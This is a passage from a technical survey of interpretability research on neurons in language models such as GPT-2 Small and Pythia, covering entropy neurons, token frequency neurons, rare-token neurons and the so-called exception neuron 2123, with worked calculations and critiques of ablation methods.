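Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism more drastically by removing the variable divisor from GPT-2. They replaced it with a fixed number, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model to adapt. For GPT-2 Medium this took 500 steps. Its loss on held-out web text was then 2.764, compared with 2.739 for a control model fine-tuned the same way with its LayerNorms kept.

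The same three entropy neurons were identified in the original model, the control and the version without the divisor: 1083, 1108 and 3144 in the last layer. In the original, replacing any of the three activations with its average raised the loss, and neuron 3144 had the largest effect. In the version without the divisor, these replacements no longer raised the loss.

The result supports the mechanism, but it is less independent evidence than it looks, because a neuron that writes only to directions the unembedding doesn't read can't affect the prediction once the divisor is fixed. The experiment adds evidence that fine-tuning did not give these neurons another way to affect the prediction. Their effect was already much weaker in the control model, so fine-tuning itself evidently accounts for part of the drop from the original model.

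The model without the divisor was also more confident. Its average output entropy was 2.53 nats, down from 2.86. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.034, compared with probably 0.019 for the original. The paper gives the original's error as 0.0019, but its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. Baroni and colleagues think the increase in confidence is too large to come from the loss of entropy neurons alone. Even so, the model's loss was only 0.025 nats above the control's, which suggests that a GPT-2 model with time to adapt can perform almost as well without this way of adjusting its confidence.

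### Singular values and the leading candidates

The mechanism works only if a vector in the unembedding directions with the smallest singular values has little direct effect on the prediction. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) tested this in seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Xu replaced the final residual stream's component in the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values with its average over other documents, keeping the divisor fixed. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random directions.

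As expected, the changes in the smallest directions moved the logits less than the random changes did. But on average they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much. They also changed which token was most likely in 25% to 48% of documents, depending on the model, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes.

The reason lies in how the two quantities count tokens. Write δ_t for the change in token t's logit, p_t for its probability and V for the size of the vocabulary. After removing any shift common to all logits, the squared distance that the logits move is

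D = (1/V)·Σ (δ_t − δ_s)², summed over all pairs of tokens

and for small changes, the change in the prediction (its KL divergence) is about

F = ½·Σ p_t·p_s·(δ_t − δ_s)², summed over the same pairs

D gives every pair the same weight, while F gives nearly all the weight to pairs of likely tokens. Suppose a model splits its prediction evenly between "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.2 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.2 changes the probabilities to 60% and 40%. Making the same changes to two very unlikely tokens gives the same D but barely affects the prediction. A small singular value means the vocabulary varies little overall along a direction, but the two leading candidates may still differ along it. In Xu's models, the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values accounted for several times 5% of the squared difference between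 the leading candidates' unembedding vectors.

The effect was very uneven across documents. In the median document, the change in the smallest directions raised the loss about as much as a random change did, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. The extra loss was larger where the model's prediction had low entropy.

Xu's finding doesn't refute the explanation of entropy neurons, because Xu replaced everything the residual stream held in those directions, not just the output of particular neurons. Xu also used a larger share of the directions, 5%, while Stolfo and colleagues' null space covers about 1.6% in GPT-2 Small and 1% in LLaMA2 7B. Xu didn't test either of those models. The average squared singular value in Xu's set was 31% to 41% of the average over all directions, so most of the directions in the set are weak rather than null.

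The Qwen3 models each have two or three directions in the set with singular values near zero. When Xu left these out, the change in the prediction rose from 3.5 to 7.7 times that of random changes in Qwen3-8B, and from 4.1 to 8.5 times in Qwen3-1.7B. The disproportionate effect therefore comes from directions that are weak but not null. A neuron that writes only into nearly null directions can still work as Stolfo and colleagues describe, but one that writes into the weak directions next to them might help decide between the most likely next tokens.

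If the researcher includes too many directions in the null space, a high ρ can't distinguish these two kinds of neuron, but ablation with the divisor frozen can. Weak directions might also explain why so much of the entropy neurons' effect in Pythia is direct, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Neurons that shift predictions towards overall token frequencies

A model can also become less confident by moving its prediction towards the overall token frequencies, which are a sensible guess when the context gives little information about the next token. Stolfo and colleagues measured how far the prediction was from these frequencies using KL(p_freq‖p_model), where p_freq is each token's share of the training text and p_model is the model's prediction. Across 10,000 tokens, Pythia 410M's predictions were closer to the token frequencies when the output entropy was higher.

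The distance alone doesn't identify a neuron that works this way, because entropy neurons change it too. Suppose tokens A, B and C have overall frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Halving the logits (4, 2, 0) reduces the distance from 0.245 to 0.010, although it only flattens the prediction. Stolfo and colleagues therefore defined a frequency direction in the space of logits:

v(t) = ln p_freq(t) − average of ln p_freq over the vocabulary

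This gives 0.83 for A, 0.14 for B and −0.96 for C. Adding a multiple of v raises the logits of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones.

The ablation test has the same structure as the one for entropy neurons. The researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the total effect on the loss. They then repeated the ablation but restored the logits' original component along v. With ℓ for the original logits and ℓ′ for the logits after ablation, the restored version is

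ℓ′ + [(ℓ·v − ℓ′·v)/|v|²]·v

If a neuron acts only along v, this equals ℓ and the remaining effect is zero. Stolfo and colleagues found what they call token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M. A substantial share of these neurons' effect is along v, and removing them changed the distance to the overall frequencies about as much as removing some entropy neurons did. Unlike the definition of rare-token neurons, this one doesn't depend on which tokens' predictions worsen most after the ablation.

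The share along v reached about 0.6 in both GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. In Pythia 1B, removing token frequency neurons again changed the distance about as much as removing entropy neurons. In GPT-2 Small, removing entropy neurons changed it much more, so token frequency neurons may matter less there. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training text, so the token frequencies for that model are estimates from 500 million tokens of similar web text.

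When neuron 417 in Pythia 410M's last layer becomes more active, it moves the prediction closer to the overall token frequencies. Unexpectedly, it does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur. Suppose the model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Subtracting half of v changes these to 0.71, 0.19 and 0.11. The distance to the overall frequencies falls from 0.105 to 0.037, and the entropy rises from 0.61 to 0.80.

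Other neurons adjust the probability of individual tokens. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly matter for the same predictions. Of the groups an AI model classified, it labelled 19.5% as suppressing or calibrating particular tokens. One group consists of two neurons in layer 29 that suppress words such as "fractions". After the text "we could conceivably give", removing both raised the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74. The search left out the last two layers, where entropy neurons would be, because the important neurons there were harder to separate into small groups.

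Shilov and colleagues also show that ablating neurons one at a time can be misleading. Six neurons in different layers help the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". When the other neurons in those layers were removed, removing any one of the six barely changed the prediction, but removing all six changed it drastically.

The measured effect of an entropy neuron can also depend on whether other entropy neurons are active, because several of them write into the same few directions. Suppose the rest of the residual stream has length 4 and two neurons each add 3 in the same ignored direction, for a total length of √(16 + 36), or 7.2. Removing one neuron reduces the length to 5 and multiplies the logits by 1.44. Removing the second reduces the length to 4 and multiplies them by only another 1.25.

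### Text that repeats itself

Stolfo and colleagues tested some of these neurons by giving GPT-2 Small repeated passages. Neuron 2378 became more active in the second copy. Capping its activation there at its first-copy average lowered the output entropy by up to 70%, though the entropy was already low, so the drop may be a small number of nats. Doing the same to either of two other entropy neurons, 584 or 2123 (the exception neuron), slightly raised the entropy. The weights that identify an entropy neuron therefore don't determine whether it makes the model less confident.

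The effect was weaker in natural text. In 1,000 web passages that contain the same run of six tokens twice, neuron 2378 again had the largest effect, but capping its activation lowered the entropy by at most 20%. Neuron 2870, by contrast, fired strongly only on the first few tokens of a repeat. A less confident prediction is appropriate at that point. For example, if a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and later another "Mr.", the next word may well be a different name.

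Part of the signal that activates neuron 2378 comes from induction heads. These are attention heads that attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. When the researchers disabled one such head in layer 5 by making it attend only to the first token of the text, neuron 2378's average activation in the second copy fell from about 9 to about 4. Disabling other heads in layers 5 and 6 had little effect.

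They then replaced the induction head's output with its average over second copies, which removes information about the particular token it would copy. The activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so neuron 2378 seems to respond mainly to repetition in the text. The induction head's signal reaches the neuron indirectly. MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and an attention head in the last layer contribute more directly to the neuron's activation.

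Stolfo and colleagues ran the repeated-text experiment on six token frequency neurons in Pythia 410M as well. Four of them became more active in the second copy, including neuron 417. Capping its activation had the opposite effect from capping neuron 2378:

| Neuron and text | Effect of capping on low-loss tokens | Effect of capping on high-loss tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2378 in GPT-2 Small, web text | Loss falls slightly | Loss rises |
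| 417 in Pythia 410M, repeated text | Loss rises slightly | Loss falls |

Neuron 2378 slightly raises the loss where the model is right but prevents very high losses where it is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging. Neuron 3228 in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B has the same effect. In the repeated passages, neuron 417 instead makes the model more confident, and capping its activation raised the output entropy.

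This result for neuron 417 seems to contradict its behaviour in ordinary text, where it raises the entropy. The likely explanation is that suppressing common tokens can raise or lower the entropy, depending on which token is most probable. In the earlier example, the common token A was most probable, and subtracting half of v flattened the prediction. If the model instead gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the same change raises the rare token C to 0.83 and lowers the entropy from 0.80 to 0.56. In repeated text, the model often gives a high probability to the specific word it would copy, and suppressing common alternatives would raise that probability further. Stolfo and colleagues don't propose or test this explanation, but it would account for both results.

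### Whether their activations follow the loss

Changing the entropy and tracking it are separate properties, and an ordinary correlation may not distinguish them. Suppose the logits before an entropy neuron acts are (4, 2, 0) at every position, and the neuron switches on at random, halving them. The output entropy is 0.83 when the neuron is on and 0.44 when it is off, so its activation correlates perfectly with entropy even though it carries no information about the text. If the original logits give the correct probabilities, the neuron also correlates with the loss, which averages 0.56 when the neuron is on and 0.44 when the neuron is off.

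To remove the neuron's own effect from the correlation, a researcher can hold its activation at its average, recompute the entropy and loss at every position, and correlate them with the original activation. In the example, the correlation of 1 with entropy disappears because the recomputed entropy is the same everywhere. If a correlation remains, the neuron tracks some aspect of the prediction's difficulty that it doesn't cause itself. For a last-layer neuron, this test takes little compute because only the final normalisation and the unembedding have to run again.

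Stolfo and colleagues didn't report correlations between neuron activations and the loss, but their examples suggest that neuron 2378's activation is a poor predictor of the loss. The neuron becomes more active in repeated text, where the next token is usually easy to predict. It also activated after the token "Mes" in a web passage, where GPT-2 Small confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy", and its activity reduced a very high loss. In both cases, the model would be very confident without the neuron. If the neuron responds to that confidence, it could be highly active before some of the easiest tokens and some of the hardest. Its activation could then correlate only weakly with the loss, even though it strongly affects the model's confidence.

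## How to separate hard tokens from rare ones

Rare tokens are usually harder to predict than common ones, so a neuron that activates before rare tokens will correlate with the loss even if it doesn't respond to difficulty itself. This correlation matters especially for rare-token neurons, a group in GPT-2 and Pythia models whose removal mainly affects the prediction of rare tokens.

The loss on a token y splits exactly into a part that comes from its frequency and a part that comes from the context. With f(y) for the token's share of the training text,

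loss = −ln f(y) − ln[p(y | context)/f(y)]

The first term is the loss of a model that ignores the context and predicts each token at its overall frequency. The second term subtracts the context's contribution. If a surname makes up one in a million tokens, its first term is 13.8 nats. But if the text has already mentioned the name and the model gives it a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11 nats. A word that makes up 5% of all text has a first term of 3.0 nats, but where many words could come next and the model gives it a probability of 1%, its loss is 4.6 nats.

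Context can make rare tokens easier to predict, but they usually remain harder than common ones, partly because the model saw so few examples of them in training. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that the vectors of the rarest tokens receive about a millionth as much training signal as those of the most common tokens.

### Rare words that repeat

A rare name becomes easy to predict once the model can copy it from earlier in the text. Induction heads do much of this copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how they raise the probability of a repeated token even in sequences of random tokens.

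Frequency still has some effect on copying. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) found that Pythia models copy patterns of random tokens less reliably when the tokens are rarer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in five Pythia models. Each test sequence had five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model then had to predict the target. The words were sorted into four frequency bands, and all the words in a sequence came from the same band. Rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised, so the researchers used only lowercase words and matched their lengths across bands.

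Pythia-70M predicted the target correctly in 30.1% of sequences in the rarest band and 67.0% in the most common one. The four larger models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, were right at least 92.9% of the time in every band. Measured by accuracy, which ignores how confident the model was, a repeated rare word is nearly as easy for these larger models to predict as a common one.

### How context changes the effect of frequency

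Diffusion language models let researchers vary the amount of context directly. During training, a random share of a text's tokens is hidden, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. In *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models*, Parashar, Chagi and colleagues (2026) recorded the probability that one such model, LLaDA, gave to the correct token at about 500 million hidden positions in mathematical training data.

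On average, LLaDA was more confident about frequent tokens. The mean probability of the correct token was 0.68 for tokens that occurred 10 to 100 times and 0.88 for those that occurred more than 100,000 times. The difference depended on how much text was visible. Even rare tokens were fairly easy to predict when most of the text was visible, but once more than about half was hidden, confidence fell for all tokens and rare ones became the hardest. A second model, Dream, showed the same general trend.

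Subtracting a fixed amount of loss for each level of frequency is therefore a poor control, because it would correct too much when there is plenty of context and too little when there is hardly any. The sizes of these effects won't carry over to GPT-2, which sees only the preceding text, but a researcher can account for the same interaction between frequency and context by comparing tokens of similar frequency at similar positions in a passage.

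### Matching and regression

Suppose a researcher records two neurons' activations before 200 tokens, half of them common and half rare:

| Next token | Loss | Number of tokens | Mean activation of A | Mean activation of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Low | 80 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Common | High | 20 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rare | Low | 20 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Rare | High | 80 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Neurons A and B both seem to track hard tokens. A's activation averages 0.84 before hard tokens and 0.36 before easy ones, and B's averages 0.8 and 0.2. The researcher then pairs hard tokens with easy ones of similar frequency and drops any left unpaired, which leaves 20 common pairs and 20 rare pairs. In these pairs, the difference between hard and easy tokens disappears for A but is still 0.6 for B. Neuron A perhaps responds to contexts such as "Mr.", where a rare token is likely to follow.

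Regression keeps all the tokens. Let R be the next token's rarity, −ln f(y). The correlation between activation a and loss L after a straight-line adjustment for R is

(r_aL − r_aR·r_LR) / √[(1 − r_aR²)(1 − r_LR²)]

If a neuron correlates at 0.3 with the loss and 0.4 with rarity, and rarity correlates at 0.5 with the loss, the neuron's correlation with the loss after adjusting for rarity is 0.1/0.79, or 0.13.

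Both methods can remove some of the variation due to difficulty along with the variation due to rarity, because a context with many plausible continuations often leads to a token that is both unexpected and rare. A correlation that remains after the adjustment is good evidence of a link with difficulty, but one that shrinks is harder to interpret.

A researcher can avoid using the token that actually came next by calculating the rarity the model expects:

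expected rarity = −Σ p(v)·ln f(v) = H(p) + KL(p‖f)

Suppose three tokens have overall frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the model predicts exactly these frequencies, its entropy and its expected rarity are both 0.90. If it predicts the rarest token with 90% confidence and splits the rest evenly between the other two, its entropy falls to 0.39 but its expected rarity rises to 2.16. A neuron that tracks rarity would be more active in the second case, and one that tracks difficulty would be more active in the first.

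Repeated sequences can control for token frequency. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tests copying on sequences whose first half is random and whose second half repeats the first. Both halves contain the same tokens, so token frequencies are identical, but the tokens are much easier to predict in the second half. But repetition then becomes a confounder, because some neurons, such as GPT-2 Small's neuron 2378, respond to repetition itself.

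### Neurons with the most influence on rare tokens

In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) searched the last MLP of Pythia and GPT-2 models for neurons that matter for rare tokens. Like Stolfo and colleagues, they ablated one neuron at a time and calculated the mean absolute change in loss, but only for the rare tokens in a sample of 25,088 tokens of web text. They ranked the neurons by this influence and plotted log influence against log rank.

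The curve had three regimes. In the middle one, influence followed a power law, which is a straight line on such a plot:

ln(influence) ≈ −κ·ln(rank) + β

The most influential neurons lay above this line, in what the researchers call the plateau, although influence still fell with rank there. Beyond the power-law region was a rapid-decay region, where influence dropped much faster. In Pythia-410M, the plateau contained 1.7% of the neurons (about 70), the power-law region about 11%, and the rapid-decay region 87.4%.

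*No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025), a single-author preprint, compares rare tokens with common ones in GPT-2 XL and Pythia models. For common tokens, neurons' influence fell with rank along a power law with a κ of 1.84, so the neuron at rank 20 had about 28% of the influence of the one at rank 10. For rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons formed a plateau more than 0.5 above the fitted line on the logarithmic scale. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) also reports a plateau only for rare tokens, in several GPT-2 and Pythia models.

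The papers don't agree on what a rare token is:

| Paper | Rare tokens | Size of the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Specialization* | The less frequent half, if correctly spelled English words | 1.7% of neurons in Pythia-410M |
| *No Clustering, No Routing* | The less frequent half | Top 15 to 20 neurons |
| *Distributed Specialization* | Below the 15th percentile, without the very rarest | About 1% of neurons |

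An appendix to *No Clustering, No Routing* defines rare tokens differently, as those that occur fewer than 100 times in a corpus of web text. *Distributed Specialization* counts tokens between the 15th and 50th percentiles as common. The researchers left out the very rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently. They report that the pattern holds at several cut-offs, which makes the changing definition less worrying.

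The absence of a plateau for common tokens doesn't establish Liu's claim that the plateau neurons are largely inactive for those tokens. The ranking measures influence, and a neuron can be active without changing the loss much. The shape of a curve also doesn't identify the neurons on it. The same neuron could rank first for both rare and common tokens but lie above the line only for the rare ones.

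### Whether the neurons act together

Effective dimension measures how much the neurons in a group vary together. It is the number of principal components (separate directions of variation, taken from largest to smallest) needed to account for 95% of the variance in the group's activations. Dividing it by the number of neurons gives a value near 1 if the neurons vary independently and a much lower value if they rise and fall together.

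In *Distributed Specialization*, the ratio of components to neurons was 0.72 to 0.81 for rare-token neurons and 0.82 to 0.90 for random ones. The gap was largest in Pythia-2.8B, where the ratios were 0.72 and 0.89. In a group of 50 neurons, that would mean 36 components instead of about 45, so any coordination among rare-token neurons is modest.

Unequal variances could also produce the gap. If ten neurons are independent, but one has a variance of 1,000 and the others have a variance of 1, a single component still accounts for 99% of the total variance. Neurons whose activations vary widely tend to have more influence when ablated, so the plateau may well contain some. Scaling every neuron to the same variance before the analysis would show whether unequal variances explain the gap.

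*Emergent Specialization* compares neurons' activations over many contexts and reports an average cosine similarity of 0.41 within groups of rare-token neurons and 0.03 among random neurons. However, the correlations in its appendix are only 0.004 to 0.052 within the groups, against −0.007 to 0.017 for random neurons. In GPT-2 Large, the neurons that promote rare tokens were less correlated with one another than random neurons were.

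Cosine similarity and correlation can differ because only correlation subtracts each neuron's mean. Two unrelated neurons that both have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.2 have a cosine similarity of 0.41 and a correlation of zero. The paper also claims that rare-token neurons are active together with other neurons less often than chance would predict, but the correlations between them are within 0.006 of zero. *Distributed Specialization* doesn't repeat the 0.41 figure or that claim.

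The evidence on whether rare-token neurons form subgroups changed too. Modularity measures whether a network divides into groups with more internal connections than expected by chance. Liu linked neurons with correlated activations and found modularity of 0.03 to 0.11 for rare-token neurons, about the same as for random ones. The conference abstract of *Distributed Specialization* gives a similar result. The full paper uses mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, and reports 0.27 to 0.39 for rare-token neurons and 0.15 to 0.19 for random ones. It still concludes that the neurons don't form clusters, because the difference was statistically significant in only one of five models. But modularity was higher in all five, so the conclusion is weaker than the earlier numbers suggested.

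### Weights and training

The researchers also examined whether rare-token neurons have unusual weights. They took the weight vectors of a group of neurons, calculated the matrix of their products with one another, and looked at its eigenvalues, which show how strongly the vectors are concentrated in a few directions. The Hill estimator summarises the largest k eigenvalues, in descending order, as

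α = [(1/k)·Σ ln(λ_i/λ_k)]⁻¹

A low α means a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest. Eigenvalues of 8, 4, 2 and 1 give an α of 0.96, while 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1 give 7.4.

Across five models in *Emergent Specialization*, α was 1.57 to 4.30 for rare-token neurons and 6.37 to 9.33 for random ones. The difference is large but hard to interpret. In the theory the paper draws on, values below 2 are a sign of specialisation, and only three of the ten groups, all in GPT-2 models, were below 2. A few unusually long weight vectors could also lower α, even if the vectors all pointed in unrelated directions. Entropy neurons in GPT-2 have such vectors, and a ranking by influence could easily include them along with token frequency neurons.

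The plateau forms gradually. Early in training, the power law described even the most influential neurons. Later, about the top 4 rose above the power law, and eventually about the top 20 did. The gap in α appeared after an initial phase and persisted. This is consistent with a link between weights and influence but doesn't show that one causes the other. *Emergent Specialization* compared the boundary between the power law and the rapid decay to a phase transition in physics, a comparison that *Distributed Specialization* drops.

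### From influence to difficulty

None of these results shows that a rare-token neuron's activation indicates how hard the next token is to predict. As with entropy neurons, a neuron that switched on and off at random could rank highly because it changed the loss a lot, even though its activation contained no information about the text.

Difficulty also affects the ranking. Raising the logit of a token with probability p by a small amount δ lowers its loss by about (1 − p)·δ. If δ is 0.1, the loss falls by 0.099 when p is 1% but by 0.001 when p is 99%. Most neurons will therefore have more influence on rare tokens simply because those tokens are harder to predict. That would raise the whole curve without creating a plateau. But a neuron that acts mainly where the model is uncertain would rise more than the others, and could end up in the plateau even if it has nothing to do with rarity.

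Makou and colleagues show that an analysis can find different structures for rare and common tokens even when the model processes both in much the same way. For each frequency band in their copying task, they searched for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that is enough to perform the task. The circuits differed between bands, and in the four larger models those for rare words had more connections. Yet the connections found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. The researchers call this "phantom specialization". They treated each MLP as a unit, so their result doesn't rule out specialised neurons inside one.

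An appendix to *No Clustering, No Routing* describes matching each rare token with a common one of similar length, part of speech and position in the sentence, which isolates the effect of frequency. To isolate difficulty, a researcher would instead match tokens on frequency and let the loss vary, then check whether plateau neurons' activations differ before hard and easy tokens. The comparison should use new text and, as for entropy neurons, a loss calculated with the neuron held at its average. Repeating the influence ranking on rare and common tokens with similar losses would also help. If the plateau still appeared only for rare tokens, difficulty would be unlikely to explain it.

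## A worked case: the exception neuron in GPT-2 Small

Balogh calls neuron 2123 in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small an exception handler because it fires where the layer's usual processing seems to break down. He studied it in two single-author preprints from March and April 2026. The neuron's activity is clearly related to that of several others in its layer, but it is much less clear that it marks hard-to-predict tokens. In the March data, the next token is unusually easy to predict when the neuron fires, while the April data seem to show the opposite.

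### The search for nonlinear tokens

In March, Balogh fitted a linear map to predict the MLP's output from its input, and measured the length of the error vector at each token. He then compared how often each neuron fired (an output above 0.1) on tokens with small and large errors. Neuron 2123 fired on 0.4% of the tokens where the MLP was nearly linear and on 80.7% of those where it was most nonlinear.

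This method favours neurons with long output vectors. Suppose a neuron adds a vector of length 60 on a tenth of tokens and nothing on the rest, and a linear map can't predict when it fires. The map does best by adding the average, a vector of length 6, on every token. Its error is then 54 when the neuron fires and 6 when it doesn't, so the neuron's own output makes the tokens it fires on look nonlinear. Real firing is partly predictable, which would narrow the gap between the two errors.

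Neuron 2123 has a long output vector, which is partly why Stolfo and colleagues classed it as an entropy neuron. Balogh doesn't cite their work in either preprint. Recomputing the error without neuron 2123's own contribution would show how much of the 80.7% comes from this effect.

### The seven consensus neurons

Seven neurons in the same MLP (2, 1245, 1831, 2361, 2460, 2600 and 2928) are active for most tokens but tend to be inactive when the exception neuron fires. Balogh calls them consensus neurons and calls the number active at a token that token's consensus level.

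In April, Balogh gave each of them a linguistic role. Neuron 2600 fires on currency signs, dates and names, neuron 2928 on ordinals and lists, and neuron 2 on words such as "and" and "but" in the middle of a clause. He based the labels on the tokens each neuron fires on most, and nobody has checked them against an independent source, such as a part-of-speech tagger.

The March results change steadily with the consensus level:

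| Active consensus neurons | Share of tokens | Exception neuron fires | Average length of MLP output | Next-token perplexity | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | 5.4 | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 | 7.3 | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | 12.2 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | 20.3 | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | 19.5 | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | 39.1 | 17.6% |
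| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | 49.3 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | 39.5 | 10.1% |

These counts imply a strong relationship, with about 2.1 of the seven consensus neurons active when the exception neuron fires and about 5.6 active when it is silent. But Balogh's description of the exception neuron as a "vote counter" can't be literally true, because neurons in the same MLP don't receive one another's activations as input. All eight must be responding to related features of the same residual stream.

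### Controls for the relationship

Balogh repeated the March measurement with 1,000 random groups of neurons. For each group, he calculated how much the exception neuron's firing rate fell from tokens where none of the group's neurons were active to tokens where all of them were. The largest fall was 53.5 percentage points, compared with 94.3 for the consensus neurons.

Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison somewhat favors the consensus neurons. Balogh selected them from a layer of 3,072, and a selected group will usually beat a random one. A stricter control would repeat the selection for other neurons that fire about as often as neuron 2123, then measure the fall on new text. In April, Balogh reapplied his selection criteria and found the same seven neurons, but he used text from the same collection of Wikipedia articles.

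A second statistic from the March paper is much less convincing. Balogh reports that the exception neuron and the consensus neurons are 93% to 98% mutually exclusive, but 220 random groups scored higher than the consensus neurons on exclusivity alone. This may be because the figure seems to be the share of all tokens on which the exception neuron and a given consensus neuron don't fire together, which averages about 97% based on the counts in the table. It can't be the share of the exception neuron's tokens on which a consensus neuron is silent, because each consensus neuron is still active about 30% of the time when the exception neuron fires.

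By that measure, a neuron that rarely fires is exclusive with almost every other neuron. If the exception neuron fired on 11.3% of tokens and an unrelated neuron on 75%, they would fire together on 8.5% of tokens and be 91.5% exclusive. Two unrelated neurons that each fire on 5% of tokens would be 99.75% exclusive. The fall in firing rate across consensus levels is better evidence because it depends on when the neurons fire as well as how often.

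The relationship also disappears in an untrained GPT-2, where Balogh found that the exception neuron's firing rate varied by less than 2 points across consensus levels. He lists overall firing rates of about 64% in the untrained network and 11.3% in the trained one, but these seem to come from different rules for what counts as firing. With GPT-2's standard initial weights, inputs to GELU have a standard deviation of about 0.55. The output would then exceed 1.0, his April threshold for strong firing, on about 2% of tokens, and its absolute value would exceed 0.1, his April threshold for ordinary firing, on about 70%.

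So the 64% should probably be compared with the trained neuron's 70.9% under the ordinary rule, which leaves little difference in firing rate. The rule also affects the fall across consensus levels. Balogh says the fall persists at six thresholds between 0.01 and 1.0, but says only that it is at least 11 points. Comparing the trained and untrained networks under one rule would show how much of the 94-point fall comes from training.

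### Removing the layer and removing the neuron

To test whether the consensus level matters for the prediction, Balogh set the whole MLP's output to zero at each token. Perplexity rose by 43.3% (a loss increase of 0.36 nats) where no consensus neuron was active and by 10.1% (0.10 nats) where all seven were.

The MLP's output is also 2.8 times as long at no consensus as at full consensus, so Balogh removed a much larger vector in the no-consensus case. Subtracting random vectors of the same lengths would show how much of the difference comes from length alone. Replacing the output with its average instead of zero would also help.

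Balogh measured the MLP's effect on the prediction as well as on the loss. The KL divergence between the predictions with and without the MLP was 0.414 at no consensus and 0.212 at full consensus. Even at no consensus, the MLP raised the probability of the correct token only by a factor of 1.15, so he concludes that it mostly redistributes probability across many tokens. Some of this redistribution could be a change in overall confidence caused by the final LayerNorm's divisor. Repeating the test with the divisor frozen, as Stolfo and colleagues did for single neurons, would separate that effect from the rest.

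Zeroing neuron 2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1% at every consensus level. Forcing it on where all seven consensus neurons were active had no measurable effect. Balogh therefore calls the neuron diagnostic rather than causal. These results rule out a large effect on average loss in ordinary text, but not a small effect on confidence like the one capping it produced in repeated passages.

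### Three tiers of neurons

In April, Balogh looked at what else happens when neuron 2123 is strongly active, with an output above 1.0. He sorted 20 neurons, including neuron 2123 itself, into three tiers according to how often they fire on those tokens, then zeroed each tier on 204,800 tokens:

| Tier | Neurons | Firing rate on those tokens | Share of MLP output length | Change in perplexity when zeroed |
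|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | 90–100% | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 35–88% | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 14–37% | 4% | −0.3% |
| All three | 20 | | | +2.1% |

The combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects (1.2%), so the tiers probably partly compensate for one another. Balogh doesn't compare the tiers with random sets of neurons. A comparison with sets of the same size and similar output lengths would show whether 2.1% is unusual.

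The Core neurons almost always fire together. Balogh measures this with the Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both neurons fire divided by the number on which at least one does. Every pair scores at least 0.91, and one reaches 0.998. His baseline is 0.90, the similarity expected of two independent neurons that each fire on 95% of tokens. But if each fired on 99.9%, the expected similarity would be 0.998. He gives only a range of firing rates for the Core, so it's hard to tell how much of the similarity exceeds what independent firing would produce.

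There is also a discrepancy in the firing rates. The Differentiators include neuron 584, which fires on 6.2% of all tokens. If it fires on at least 35% of exception tokens, as its tier implies, it is at least 5.6 times as common there. Yet the highest such ratio that Balogh reports for the layer is 2.0. (A separate table gives neuron 584 a ratio of 1.33, but that table counts neuron 2123 as firing on 70.9% of tokens.)

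Balogh interprets the tiers partly by applying the unembedding to their output vectors. The Core vectors favour function words such as "the", "in" and "and", and he describes them as resetting the prediction to a generic vocabulary. He also added the tiers to the residual stream in order. For the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the model predicted "moon" before the last MLP, and adding the Core moved the prediction towards "the". The Differentiators then suppressed wrong candidates, and the remaining neurons restored "moon". Ten of 12 prompts showed this pattern.

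However, the unembedding is a poor guide to the entropy neurons among them, because these barely affect the logits directly. They include neurons 2123 and 2910 in the Core, and neurons 584 and 2378, which Balogh describes as a pair that suppresses wrong candidates. The weak direct effect on the logits could simply be why the Core supplies 54% of the output's length but has so little effect on perplexity. Balogh's explanation is that the Core adds a roughly constant offset, which the rest of the residual stream overwrites.

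The consensus neurons may also act mainly through the divisor, which would be worth measuring. Balogh gives a cosine similarity of 0.838 between neuron 2123's output vector and the average output vector of the consensus neurons. If neuron 2123's vector has almost no direct effect on the logits, then at least 0.838², or about 70%, of the squared length of the consensus average lies in directions that also have almost no such effect.

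### Whether the next token is easy or hard

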